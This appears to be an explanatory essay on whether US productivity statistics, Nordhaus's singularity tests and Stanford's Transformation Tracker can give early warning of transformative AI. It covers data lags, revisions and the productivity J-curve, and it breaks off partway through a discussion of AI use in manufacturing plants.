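# Can productivity statistics serve as an early warning of transformative AI?

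## What the statistics measure and what an early warning must do

Productivity statistics compare what an economy produces with what goes into producing it. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles them and publishes quarterly figures for output per hour of work and for the share of business output that workers receive as pay. Economists mostly use these numbers to study living standards and inflation. Some now also ask whether, if artificial intelligence began to transform the economy very quickly, the numbers would show it soon enough for a government to respond.

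The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* defines transformative AI as a technology-driven economic transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but far faster. The lab's main example is an economy in which a shortage of labor no longer limits output, because intelligent machines multiply and improve themselves. Productivity growth can vary considerably without a change on that scale. US labor productivity grew 2.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, and even the faster period was not comparable to the Industrial Revolution. But an early warning must detect the transformation while its effect on productivity is still small and hard to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs.

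### The measures

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output divided by hours worked, so its growth rate is roughly the growth in output minus the growth in hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that private nonfarm businesses raised output by 2.6 percent in 2025 with 0.4 percent more hours, so their labor productivity rose 2.2 percent. The measure's main strength is its simplicity, but nearly anything can raise it. A warehouse that buys forklifts will move more boxes per hour, and so will one that hires staff with more experience or arranges its shelves better.

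To separate these causes economists use growth accounting, a method that goes back to a 1957 paper by Robert Solow. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the agency's handbook of methods, the equation comes to this:

*labor productivity growth = (capital's share × capital deepening) + (labor's share × growth in labor quality) + TFP growth*

Capital deepening is growth in capital per hour worked, such as more forklifts per warehouse worker or more computing power per programmer. Capital's share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital, and labor's share is the rest. Labor quality, which the Bureau calls labor composition, rises when hours shift toward workers whose age, education and similar characteristics are associated with higher pay. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is whatever remains.

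Suppose output grows 3 percent in a year and hours grow 1 percent, so labor productivity grows 2 percent. If capital grows 4 percent, capital per hour grows 3 percent. With a capital share of 0.4, capital deepening accounts for 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points of the 2. If labor quality grows 0.5 percent, it accounts for another 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. The remaining 0.5 points are TFP growth, which is calculated by subtraction and not observed directly. The Bureau's actual split for 2025 was 0.9 points from capital deepening, 0.4 from labor quality and 0.8 from TFP (their sum differs from the total by a tenth because of rounding).

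Because TFP is a leftover, errors in measuring other quantities end up in it. Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, point out that mistakes in measuring capital distort TFP growth but not labor productivity growth. The method also needs some strong assumptions. Markets must be competitive enough that each input earns the value of what it adds, and doubling all inputs must double output. The basic Solow model also assumes that technical progress does not favor one input over another, which fits AI poorly because people buy it largely to replace labor.

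Gains from AI could appear in more than one term of the equation. If a firm buys servers and software, and the extra output only matches what they should contribute, the gain counts as capital deepening and TFP does not change. In Anderson and Kliesen's account of the 1990s, TFP rises among the users of a technology when they reorganize their operations, and among its makers when they get more computing power from the same inputs. The distinction matters for projections because a burst of capital deepening tapers off once capital per hour reaches its new level.

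TFP also moves for reasons unrelated to technology. In a slump, firms often keep skilled workers they will need later (labor hoarding), even though there is less for them to do. Output falls by more than hours, so measured TFP falls even if technology hasn't changed. Utilization-adjusted TFP is meant to remove this effect. Because there is no direct measure of how hard people work, *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity* (Fernald 2014) uses hours per worker as a proxy. The reasoning is that when a firm short of labor keeps people longer, it is probably also working them harder and running its machines for more of the week. Fernald applies estimates of how strongly these changes are related in each industry to quarterly data on hours, then subtracts the resulting estimate of utilization growth from TFP growth.

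The correction for utilization can be large. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Total Factor Productivity* page, which keeps the series current, shows that TFP fell at an annual rate of 0.34 percent in the second quarter of 2026 while utilization rose 1.85 percent, so adjusted TFP fell 2.19 percent. Over the four quarters ending then, unadjusted TFP grew 1.1 percent and adjusted TFP shrank 0.42 percent. It's a little uncomfortable that an adjustment based on a proxy can turn measured growth into decline. Fernald claims only that the quarterly series improves on more naive measures.

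The labor share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as wages and benefits. It equals pay per hour divided by the value of output per hour, so it falls whenever productivity, or output per hour, grows faster than pay per hour measured in the same prices. That is why people watch it for signs of automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7 percent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The number is partly guesswork because self-employed people's income mixes pay with profit, and the Bureau assumes that they earn as much per hour as employees do.

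### Where the numbers come from, and when

The output figure in the ratio comes from another agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, the official system for measuring output, income and investment. Its statisticians start from gross domestic product (GDP) and subtract the output of general government, households and nonprofit institutions. They estimate output in those sectors mainly from workers' earnings, so measured productivity there barely changes even when actual productivity does. Excluding these sectors makes the headline figure cleaner, but the figure would then mostly miss a dramatic change in how a tax office or a nonprofit hospital does its work.

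Data on hours worked come mainly from a monthly survey of employers. Employers report the hours they pay for, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a separate compensation survey to subtract paid leave. A household survey supplies the off-the-clock hours of salaried staff and the hours of the self-employed.

Neither half is available when a quarter ends. The third quarter of 2026 closed on 30 September, and its figures have followed the usual timetable:

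| Date | Release | Days after the quarter's end |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2026 | First GDP estimate | 29 |
| 5 November 2026 | First productivity figure | 36 |
| 25 November 2026 | Second GDP estimate | 56 |
| 8 December 2026 | Revised productivity figure | 69 |
| 4 February 2027 | Second revision, with the first fourth-quarter figure | 127 |

Each productivity figure relies on the GDP estimate released just before it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent, and the bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised this to 4.3 percent. That revision accounts for most of the increase in estimated productivity growth from 3.6 percent in November to 4.9 percent in December.

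A change that began on 1 July would not have appeared in any official productivity figure until 5 November, about four months later, and then only as part of a three-month average. Releases can also be delayed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Schedule of Releases and Revisions for Productivity Program* listed the figure for the third quarter of 2025 for release on 6 November. Then the federal government shut down for 43 days, and the figure came out on 8 January 2026, according to The Productivity Institute, a British research body.

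TFP figures take longer to appear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its preliminary economy-wide figure for 2025 on 19 March 2026. The preliminary version sorts capital into 6 broad types of asset, while the full version uses 90. The Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 followed on 20 November 2026, almost eleven months after the year ended. The delay is even longer for narrowly defined manufacturing industries, whose 2023 figures arrived in June 2026, according to the Bureau's *News Releases* page. These delays make it hard to check whether gains are concentrated in the industries that use AI most. The San Francisco Fed's quarterly series is much quicker (its second-quarter figures were up by 10 August), but it covers the business sector as a whole, not individual industries.

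The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises each quarterly figure after about 30 days and again about 60 days later, as late survey returns and better source data arrive. It says that about 80 percent of the time the second revised figure is between 1.0 point below and 1.3 points above the first. Labor productivity grew 1.5 percent a year between late 2007 and late 2019 and has grown 2.3 percent a year since. That 0.8-point difference is smaller than a normal revision to one quarter can be, so no one can tell from a single first estimate which of the two growth rates the economy is on.

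Annual revisions reach further back. Each year the Bureau of Economic Analysis revises its output estimates for the past five years. Statisticians also correct the payroll survey each year through a benchmark revision, which replaces estimates from a sample of employers with a nearly full count of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) incorporated the latest benchmark revision into its productivity data on 5 March. Two weeks later, partly because of that revision, it reissued industry figures for 2024 that it had published only three months earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*, 2026).

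At longer intervals, the Bureau of Economic Analysis carries out a comprehensive revision of the national accounts, which goes back ten years or more and can change the definition of output. All these revisions add up. Anderson and Kliesen found that some revisions to the 1990s data were large enough to reverse the first conclusions about whether productivity growth had sped up or slowed down. A fair test of any warning sign therefore has to use real-time data, meaning the figures as first published, because an indicator that seems to give early warning in today's revised series may have given none at the time.

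### What counts as a warning

A leading indicator moves before the thing of interest, as building permits do before construction. A coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Labor productivity is coincident with changes in how the economy produces things, more or less by definition, but publication delays and revisions make it closer to a lagging indicator for anyone who has to act on it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab prefers to track direct measures of this kind over what it calls "leading, speculative indicators", reasoning that the effects of a transformation should ultimately become visible in them. This is a sensible way to confirm that a transformation has happened, but the effects could become visible too late to serve as a warning.

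An early-warning indicator can be judged by its lead time, how often it stays flat while a change is under way, and how often it raises a false alarm. Lead time is how far ahead of the change the indicator moves, counted from the day someone can read it. Misses and false alarms trade off against each other. Suppose a crude rule raised an alarm whenever annual labor productivity growth passed 2.5 percent. Growth was 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, so the rule would have raised an alarm for 2024 but not for 2025. A 5 percent threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but by the time growth had passed it year after year, the transformation would already have arrived.

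The Stanford lab sets its thresholds more carefully. For each of twelve series, it fits a trend to the years up to 2019, simulates how the series would move if it only fluctuated around its 2010 level on that trend, and compares recent readings with the simulations. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and the 95th as mild evidence. A series in which nothing had changed would reach the "strong" threshold about one time in twenty. If the twelve series moved independently, the chance of at least one reaching it by luck would be about 46 percent. The series don't move independently, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it's a good reason not to read too much into any single series.

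In July 2026 the lab rated labor productivity and TFP neutral and saw no decisive evidence overall. It rated capital's share of income, roughly the mirror image of the labor share, as strong evidence, but noted that the share was continuing its historical upward trend. The remaining standard is whether an indicator identifies the cause. A rise that was well under way before today's AI existed is weak evidence of AI's influence. TFP has a similar problem because, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it captures the combined effect of new technology, better organization, economies of scale and shifts of resources between firms. Growth accounting can show that output rose by more than the inputs explain, but it has no term for AI's contribution.

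People disagree about how well the official figures would meet these standards, and there are roughly four views. Some trust the figures because a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would be far too big not to show up in output per hour. Others expect the figures to lag, because firms must first retrain staff and redesign their work, and the national accounts don't count most of that effort as investment. A third group thinks the figures will miss much of the change altogether, since the accounts mainly record what people pay for and a good deal of what AI does is free or hard to price. A fourth would rather watch the AI laboratories, because they expect powerful systems to exist for some time before any economic statistic moves. Many people hold several of these views at once, but the views still lead to different readings of the same number. If the figure on 4 February is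 unremarkable, someone who trusts the official statistics can take real comfort from it, while the others would say it rules out very little.

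## The case for trusting the official statistics

People who trust the official figures argue that transformative AI would change the economy too much for the figures to miss. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the US economy up to 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, GDP grows 15 percent a year, and the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Most revisions to a quarterly productivity figure stay within about 1.3 points, so ordinary errors couldn't hide a change that large. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to GDP growth, which the official figures could easily miss, but a change that small wouldn't be transformative.

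On this view, a technology is transformative only if it changes the economy, however much it amazes people. Nordhaus (2021) makes the argument most fully in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, using computing as his main example. He calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. Yet TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was much slower after 1970 (Nordhaus 2017, an earlier draft with the same title). He explains that making almost anything takes labor, energy and natural resources as well as information. If information can't easily replace those other inputs, cheaper computing eventually adds little to growth.

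The official figures also go back far enough to show what normal variation looks like. Nordhaus could follow TFP growth back to 1890 and consumer spending in 89 categories back to 1929. The statistical agencies publish their methods and have nothing to gain from making AI look powerful. AI companies don't control the GDP figure, whereas they can choose which test results to announce or train a model to do well on a particular test.

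### How growth would accelerate

Nordhaus defines the "singularity" as the point when advances in information technology cross some boundary and economic growth starts to rise rapidly. He considers two routes to it, one through what people buy and one through how firms produce.

The first route depends on how households divide their spending. Suppose computing gets cheaper every year and haircuts don't. If people respond by spending a growing share of their money on computing, the fast-improving sector comes to dominate the economy and average growth rises. If computing's share shrinks instead, haircuts dominate and growth slows, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus found a small effect of this kind. The categories with the steepest price declines had lost a little of their share of spending, which reduced consumption growth by roughly 0.1 percent a year.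 Even if their share had grown, overall growth could not have risen above the rate of the fastest-improving sector, so this route can't produce a singularity.

The second route can. In Nordhaus's model, firms combine labor with information capital, such as computers and software. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms switch from one input to the other when relative prices change. With an elasticity of 1.25, a 1 percent fall in the price of capital relative to labor leads firms to use about 1.25 percent more capital per unit of labor, so capital's share of total costs rises. With an elasticity of 0.8 they use only 0.8 percent more, and capital's share falls. Output then grows as follows:

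*output growth = capital's share × (growth in the amount of capital + growth in capital's productivity) + labor's share × growth in labor*

If labor is constant and the two capital terms add up to 12 percent a year, output grows 4.8 percent a year when capital's share is 40 percent and 9.6 percent when it is 80 percent. When the elasticity is above one, the share keeps rising toward 100 percent. Households in the model also save a constant fraction of their income, so faster growth leads to more investment in capital, which raises growth again, and growth never reaches a constant rate. When the elasticity is below one, capital's share shrinks toward zero and the supply of labor limits growth, however good computers become. When it is exactly one, the share stays constant, and growth eventually becomes constant too.

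Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labor, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25, and capital whose productivity rises 10 percent a year. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising 200 percent a year, even though workers' share of income is heading toward zero.

The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this simulation although the rate of innovation never changes. All the acceleration comes from the slow rise in capital's share and the saving that follows from it. The model is encouraging for anyone who relies on statistics largely because capital's share would climb for decades before growth became explosive. In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus writes that the point at which capital takes all of income "is far off and will flash warning signals", which would give people time to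 think about how to organize such a society.

But the slow pace follows from the assumption that capital's productivity rises at a fixed rate. If AI took over a growing share of research, that productivity might improve faster every year, and the process could take much less than 70 years. Nordhaus does discuss models in which research feeds on its own results, but he notes that growth economists haven't taken the explosive versions seriously, partly because productivity growth had not accelerated and partly because those versions assume away diminishing returns to research. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model without the fixed rate, in which the economy accumulates data as it produces, and growth can become explosive even if additional data brings steeply diminishing returns. The model also departs from Nordhaus's assumption that capital and labor substitute easily, so an economy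 could, in principle, be heading for explosive growth while failing the first of his tests.

### Nordhaus's six tests

The introduction to the published paper states that the tests "can give early warning signs" of a singularity, so Nordhaus meant them for the purpose at issue here. The 2017 draft applies them to US data that end around 2014, with these results:

1. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor should be above one, since the mechanism depends on it. Nordhaus couldn't reliably distinguish the economy-wide estimates from exactly one, so he called the result ambiguous.
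2. Productivity growth should be rising. It wasn't: TFP grew only 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus regards this as the model's most important prediction but a weak way to identify the cause, because productivity can speed up for many other reasons.
3. Capital's share of income should be rising toward 100 percent. This test was positive, with the share up about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000. Nordhaus treated these as upper bounds because housing and measurement problems might account for a substantial part of the increase.
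4. Capital should be growing ever faster relative to output, after an adjustment for quality that counts a better computer as more capital. The ratio had instead drifted down since 1960, so the test was negative.
5. Information capital should make up a growing share of all capital. This was also positive, mainly because of intellectual property such as software. The share of computers and other information equipment had recently declined.
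6. Productivity growth that the national accounts miss should be increasing. Nobody can look up uncounted growth, so Nordhaus checked indirectly. If firms' computers and software were improving much faster than the statistics showed, the missing improvement would turn up as TFP growth in the industries that use them. He found no broad increase of that kind, and scored the test negative.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He estimated how far away it was by extending the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

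The test results are more convincing than the projected dates, because a straight-line projection assumes that a series will keep its present pace, whereas the theory predicts acceleration. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labor share falls 15 points in about four years, so capital's share rises roughly eight times as fast as in Nordhaus's projection. A forecaster who extended the trend just before such a change would have predicted that it was generations away.

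### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Nordhaus's data end years before the current generation of AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has updated his approach in the Transformation Tracker, the twelve series whose thresholds were discussed earlier. The tracker keeps his tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share.

The lab dropped two of the other tests for lack of usable data. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labor are hard to keep timely and consistent, and nobody regularly publishes estimates of the growth that the accounts miss, though the lab hopes to supply some from its own GDP-B project. Its objection to the capital-output test is more fundamental, because the ratio could move either way. It would rise if companies built a great deal of capital before automation raised output much, then fall as each unit of capital produced more. In the final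 stage of Nordhaus's model, output per unit of capital likewise grows without limit unless one adjusts the capital for quality.

The lab also added several series. Output growth is an obvious one, and labor productivity must rise if output grows while hours stay flat or fall. Nordhaus gives the example of airline pilots, where output per pilot doubles when two pilots become one and rises without limit when one becomes none. The lab included energy use and electricity generation because a vast stock of computers would need power, and real interest rates because expectations of fast growth should raise them.

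The least familiar additions are the network-adjusted capital shares. When someone buys a laptop, part of the price goes to the manufacturer's workers, part to its owners, and the rest to suppliers, who divide it in the same way. The network-adjusted share is the fraction of the price that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. A share of 100 percent would mean that no human labor went into the good at any stage, including making the machines that produce it. The lab tracks this share for electronics, along with the highest share in any industry.

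The readings for 1 July 2026 were:

| Series | Evidence of transformation | Recent behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly down |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share | Neutral | Flat, below an earlier peak |
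| Growth in primary energy use | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively outside its past range |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to early-2000s levels |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
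| Capital's share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |

That makes six neutral readings, four mild, two strong and none "contradictory". The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. The May readings in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) had been seven neutral, three mild and two strong, so the net change was one series moving from neutral to mild. The neutral productivity readings fit with a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far.

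On an earlier version of the site, called the Takeoff Tracker, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cautioned that movements in these series would be consistent with explosive growth but would not prove that it was coming. For example, software's share of business assets could rise simply because companies are buying more software.

### How the lab sorts the readings

To simulate an unchanged economy, the lab first fits a straight-line trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of high readings to follow high readings. It then uses the fitted model to generate an artificial history and refits the model to that history. Refitting accounts for the uncertainty in a trend estimated from only about twenty years of data, because each artificial history gives a slightly different trend.

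The lab uses each refitted model to simulate the years after 2019, with the trend held at its 2010 value. It averages both the real and the simulated data over one year before comparing them. The "mild" band begins at the 80th percentile, the "strong" band begins at the 95th, and the "contradictory" band covers the 20th and below. Results between the 20th and the 80th are neutral. For measures such as capital's share, the lab first converts the percentages to an unbounded scale so that no simulation can produce a share above 100 percent.

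By construction, a series in which nothing has changed has a 20 percent chance of scoring mild or strong. Among twelve such series, about 2.4 would be expected to score mild or strong by chance, and another 2.4 to score contradictory. In fact, six scored mild or strong and none scored contradictory. If the series were independent, six or more would score that high by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Taken at face value, this is fairly good evidence that something has changed, which is hard to square with a verdict of "no decisive evidence".

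The calculation overstates the evidence for the transformation hypothesis, though, because the series aren't independent. Three of them measure information capital in slightly different ways, and a surge in output would usually raise labor productivity too, so several high readings at once are more likely than the 2 percent figure implies.

Freezing the trend at 2010 causes a bigger problem. If capital's share had kept rising 0.47 points a year, the pace Nordhaus projected from data ending in 2015, it would be about 7.5 points above its 2010 level by 2026. If the share normally fluctuated by a point or two, it would score "strong" even though its trend had not changed in a quarter of a century. Both of the strong readings in July belong to series that the lab itself described as continuing a historical upward trend. Without those two, four of the remaining ten series scored mild and none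 scored strong. That result isn't very remarkable, since ten independent series would match or exceed it by chance about 12 percent of the time.

The frozen trend has the opposite effect on productivity. US labor productivity grew more slowly from 2007 to 2019 than in the years just before, so a line fitted to growth rates over the whole period slopes downward. The line is higher in 2010 than it would be in 2026 if the decline continued. The faster growth since 2019 therefore looks more ordinary under the lab's method than it would against the continued trend.

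The Stanford Digital Economy Lab deliberately chose a method that counts a declining series as evidence only once it recovers, but also counts the continuation of an upward trend. There is a reasonable argument for counting continued trends, since Nordhaus's model predicts a long, steady increase in capital's share in the decades before growth takes off. But housing, market power or something else could cause the same increase. Comparing each series with its continued trend as well would make it possible to tell an old trend from a new break.

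The mild reading for information equipment needs similar caution. Information equipment fell as a share of business equipment from 2000 to 2015 and has since returned to about its level in the early 2000s, which was not followed by a transformation.

I would put more weight on the neutral readings.

The two network-adjusted capital shares bear directly on whether machines are starting to build machines without human labor. Neither is rising, and neither has an earlier upward trend that would make this harder to interpret. Together with flat readings for output and productivity growth, they are good evidence that no transformation was well under way in the measured economy by mid-2026.

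The Tracker may not give advance notice of transformative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab prefers direct measures to leading ones, so the Tracker mainly tests whether the change has arrived. The one-year averaging adds to the delay, because six months after a jump in growth, only half of the jump appears in the average. Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, writes in its research note that society must not rely on "anecdotes or lagging indicators", and the lab runs a separate monthly dashboard of payroll data to pick up earlier signs.

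The faster the change, the more the delay matters. In Nordhaus's simulation, the growth rate takes about 70 years to reach extreme levels, so even a five-year lag would do little harm. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the economy goes from roughly normal growth to 15 percent a year by 2030, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish only about sixteen quarterly productivity figures in that time.

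## The case that gains appear late: the productivity J-curve

Firms can take years to learn how to use a new technology well, which adds to the delay from slow publication. Their measured productivity may stay flat or even fall in the meantime. Robert Solow, whose work underlies growth accounting, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for about two decades, yet productivity growth had slowed. Economists came to call this the Solow paradox.

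One possible answer is that computers weren't everywhere. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) lists this first in its review of the common explanations, on the grounds that computers were a relatively small share of the capital stock. In a workshop talk, *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) put them at about 5 percent of American business equipment in the late 1980s, twice their share ten years earlier. Even if firms had doubled their stock of computers, they would have had only 5 percent more equipment. If this were the full explanation, the statistics would not be missing any gains, and anyone watching for AI's effects could wait until AI became a larger part of the economy.

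### Why factories gained so slowly from electricity

The economic historian Paul David pointed out in *Computer and Dynamo* that people in 1900 could have made Solow's complaint about electricity. He presented a short version of the argument to the American Economic Association in 1990. In History News Network's retelling, a steam-powered factory ran a whole production line from one huge engine. Drive belts carried the power, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed.

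Buteau, summarizing David's work in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, writes that factories gained almost nothing when they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else. The main gains came when each machine got its own small motor, which let factories do without heavy overhead shafts, move into lighter single-story buildings and arrange machines in the order the work required.

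American factories took a generation to switch from steam to electric power. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but Devine (1983) found that steam engines still supplied around 80 percent of the power for driving machinery at the turn of the century. Electric motors supplied about 78 percent in 1929, 45 years after they were first used in a factory. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main American manufacturing groups in the 1920s.

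Much of the delay came from slow adoption rather than mismeasurement. More than half of American manufacturing establishments still had no electricity in 1919, and perfect statistics in 1905 would have shown an economy that ran mostly on steam. But the factories that did adopt electricity also had to put years of effort into rebuilding and reorganizing. David later argued that such explanations are compatible, since a change of this kind is likely to involve all of them.

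### How the accounts go wrong

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the reorganizing effort and applies the model to American data on computers. It covers general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. To get much out of one, a firm has to train its staff, redesign its processes and develop new products. Economists call the results intangible capital because, like a machine, they stay useful for years.

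The national accounts treat software and research as investment, but they leave out most other intangible investment. Syverson (2026) explains that when a company pays employees to put up an office building, the building counts as output, but when it pays them to reorganize the company around AI, the accounts count their wages as a cost but record no output. Measured productivity therefore falls during the reorganization.

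Once the new organization is in use, it helps produce things that the accounts do count. But growth accounting doesn't count the organization itself as an input, so the extra output ends up in TFP, and measured TFP growth is now too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, a little like a J.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It moves five of them to redesigning its processes, and measured output falls to 95. The next year all 100 are back in production and, thanks to the redesign, make 108 units. Measured output per worker falls 5 percent and then rises 13.7 percent (108 ÷ 95). If the accounts counted the redesign as output worth the five units those workers would otherwise have made, output in the redesign year would be 100, and growth would be zero and then 8 percent.

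Either way the firm ends at 108, so comparing the first year with the third shows growth of 8 percent. Someone watching year by year would first mistakenly see a decline and then greatly overestimate the firm's growth.

TFP needs a further correction because the redesign is now part of the firm's capital. Some of the 8 extra units are an ordinary return on that capital, and only the rest is TFP growth. Labor productivity avoids this problem because it doesn't adjust for capital, but the missing output in the middle year still distorts it.

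For the economy as a whole, Syverson's 2022 talk gives a simple formula:

*true TFP growth = (1 − h) × measured TFP growth + h × (growth in hidden investment − growth in capital)*

Here *h* is hidden investment as a share of all output, including the output that the accounts omit. Suppose *h* is 5 percent, measured TFP grows 1 percent a year and capital grows 3 percent. The error then depends on how fast hidden investment is growing:

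| Growth in hidden investment | True TFP growth | Error in the official figure of 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8% | 0.8 points too low |
| 4% | 1.0% | None |
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.2 points too high |
| −10% | 0.3% | 0.7 points too high |

The error changes sign when hidden investment grows as fast as capital and measured TFP combined, which here means 4 percent. The official figure can therefore become too high even while firms are increasing their investment in reorganizing, if that investment grows more slowly than 4 percent. The first draft of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) used a slightly simpler version, in which the sign changes when investment in the new technology grows at the same rate as capital.

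Hidden investment that is large but steady causes very little error in measured productivity. "The Productivity J-Curve" finds this for R&D, which comes with a good deal of hidden investment. Firms have spent on R&D at a stable rate for decades, so the missing output and the missing input roughly cancel.

The formula also assumes that hidden capital grows at the same rate as ordinary capital. That's doubtful in the early years, when firms have only just begun to build hidden capital. If hidden capital grows faster, the formula somewhat overstates the missing growth.

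### Estimating hidden capital from share prices

Finding *h* is the difficult part, since nobody records hidden investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from stock market valuations. If investors value a firm at more than the assets on its balance sheet, they may be paying for assets that the balance sheet omits.

The 2018 draft compared the market values of listed American companies from 1961 to 2017 with their recorded assets and accumulated R&D. A dollar of recorded assets added almost exactly a dollar to a company's market value, as it should. A dollar of R&D added roughly two to three dollars, so it seemed to come with another dollar or two of unrecorded assets.

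"The Productivity J-Curve" had no similar company data for computers, so it used a 2002 estimate by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The estimate's standard error was about $4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20. The paper used $10 for its main calculation and also tried $5, $3 and $2.

With the $10 figure, the 2021 paper puts adjusted TFP 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The first draft had 15.9 percent for 2004 and 22 percent for 2017 (the repeated 15.9 is a coincidence), so the estimates shrank by more than a quarter between versions. Most of the gap comes from software, which Syverson said in his talk accounted for 12.4 percent of the official level as of 2016, compared with 3.7 percent for hardware. Growth in hardware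 investment had slowed enough that hardware was already causing official statistics to overstate TFP growth slightly.

These are errors in the level of TFP, whereas an early warning depends on its growth. The gap widened from 11.3 to 15.9 percent in thirteen years, so the official figures must have missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. That is much smaller than 15.9 percent, but it still matters because measured TFP grew only 0.4 percent a year over the same period. It doesn't explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004, since the adjusted series slows even more than the official one.

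The late 1990s are evidence against the idea that hidden investment can conceal a productivity boom. According to the 2018 draft, software made official statistics understate TFP growth most at the end of that decade, by about 1.6 points a year. Yet official labor productivity grew nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice its pace in the 2010s. The boom looked smaller than it was, but it was still visible in the figures, though economists were slow to recognize it.

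### How much AI investment goes uncounted

The estimates for AI are rougher. In the 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much hidden AI investment would explain the fall in US GDP growth from 2.72 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17 percent in 2010–2017. The missing 0.55 points came to $107 billion of output in 2017. Companies' recorded AI investment was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016, so there would have to be $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each recorded dollar. They considered this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI spending was far smaller, and concluded that AI was only just beginning to affect the figures noticeably.

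In his talk, Syverson gave a newer estimate for Australia. The research firm IDC put the country's AI investment at $1.9 billion in 2022. Assuming five uncounted dollars for each recorded one, Australia's uncounted output was $9.5 billion, or 0.4 percent of GDP.

This figure is again a level, not a growth rate. IDC expected AI investment to grow 24 percent a year. If hidden investment grew at the same rate while capital grew 3 percent and measured TFP 1 percent, the formula gives an error of about 0.08 percentage points of growth a year, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary revisions.

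AI spending has grown a great deal since then. Syverson writes that by 2025 investment in AI infrastructure was "unmissable even in aggregate investment statistics". But multiplying all of it by five would be rash, because the $12 estimate concerns computers that firms bought for their own use, whereas AI infrastructure includes data centers that a few companies build to serve many others. A dollar spent on a data center could lead its customers to do much more reorganizing than the estimate implies, or hardly any.

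### What happened inside factories

Share prices can't show what happens inside a firm that adopts AI. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to collect data on American manufacturers' use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and combined it with performance records for tens of thousands of businesses. They count as AI any machine-based system that learns about its surroundings and makes predictions or decisions, such as a camera system that learns to spot defective products.

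At first, the plants that used more AI were less productive. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher (a typical-sized difference between plants) had 1.33 percent lower TFP. Because plants choose whether to use AI, this comparison may mix the effects of AI with other differences between them. The researchers therefore also used an instrumental variable, meaning something that influences whether a plant adopts AI but doesn't otherwise affect its productivity.

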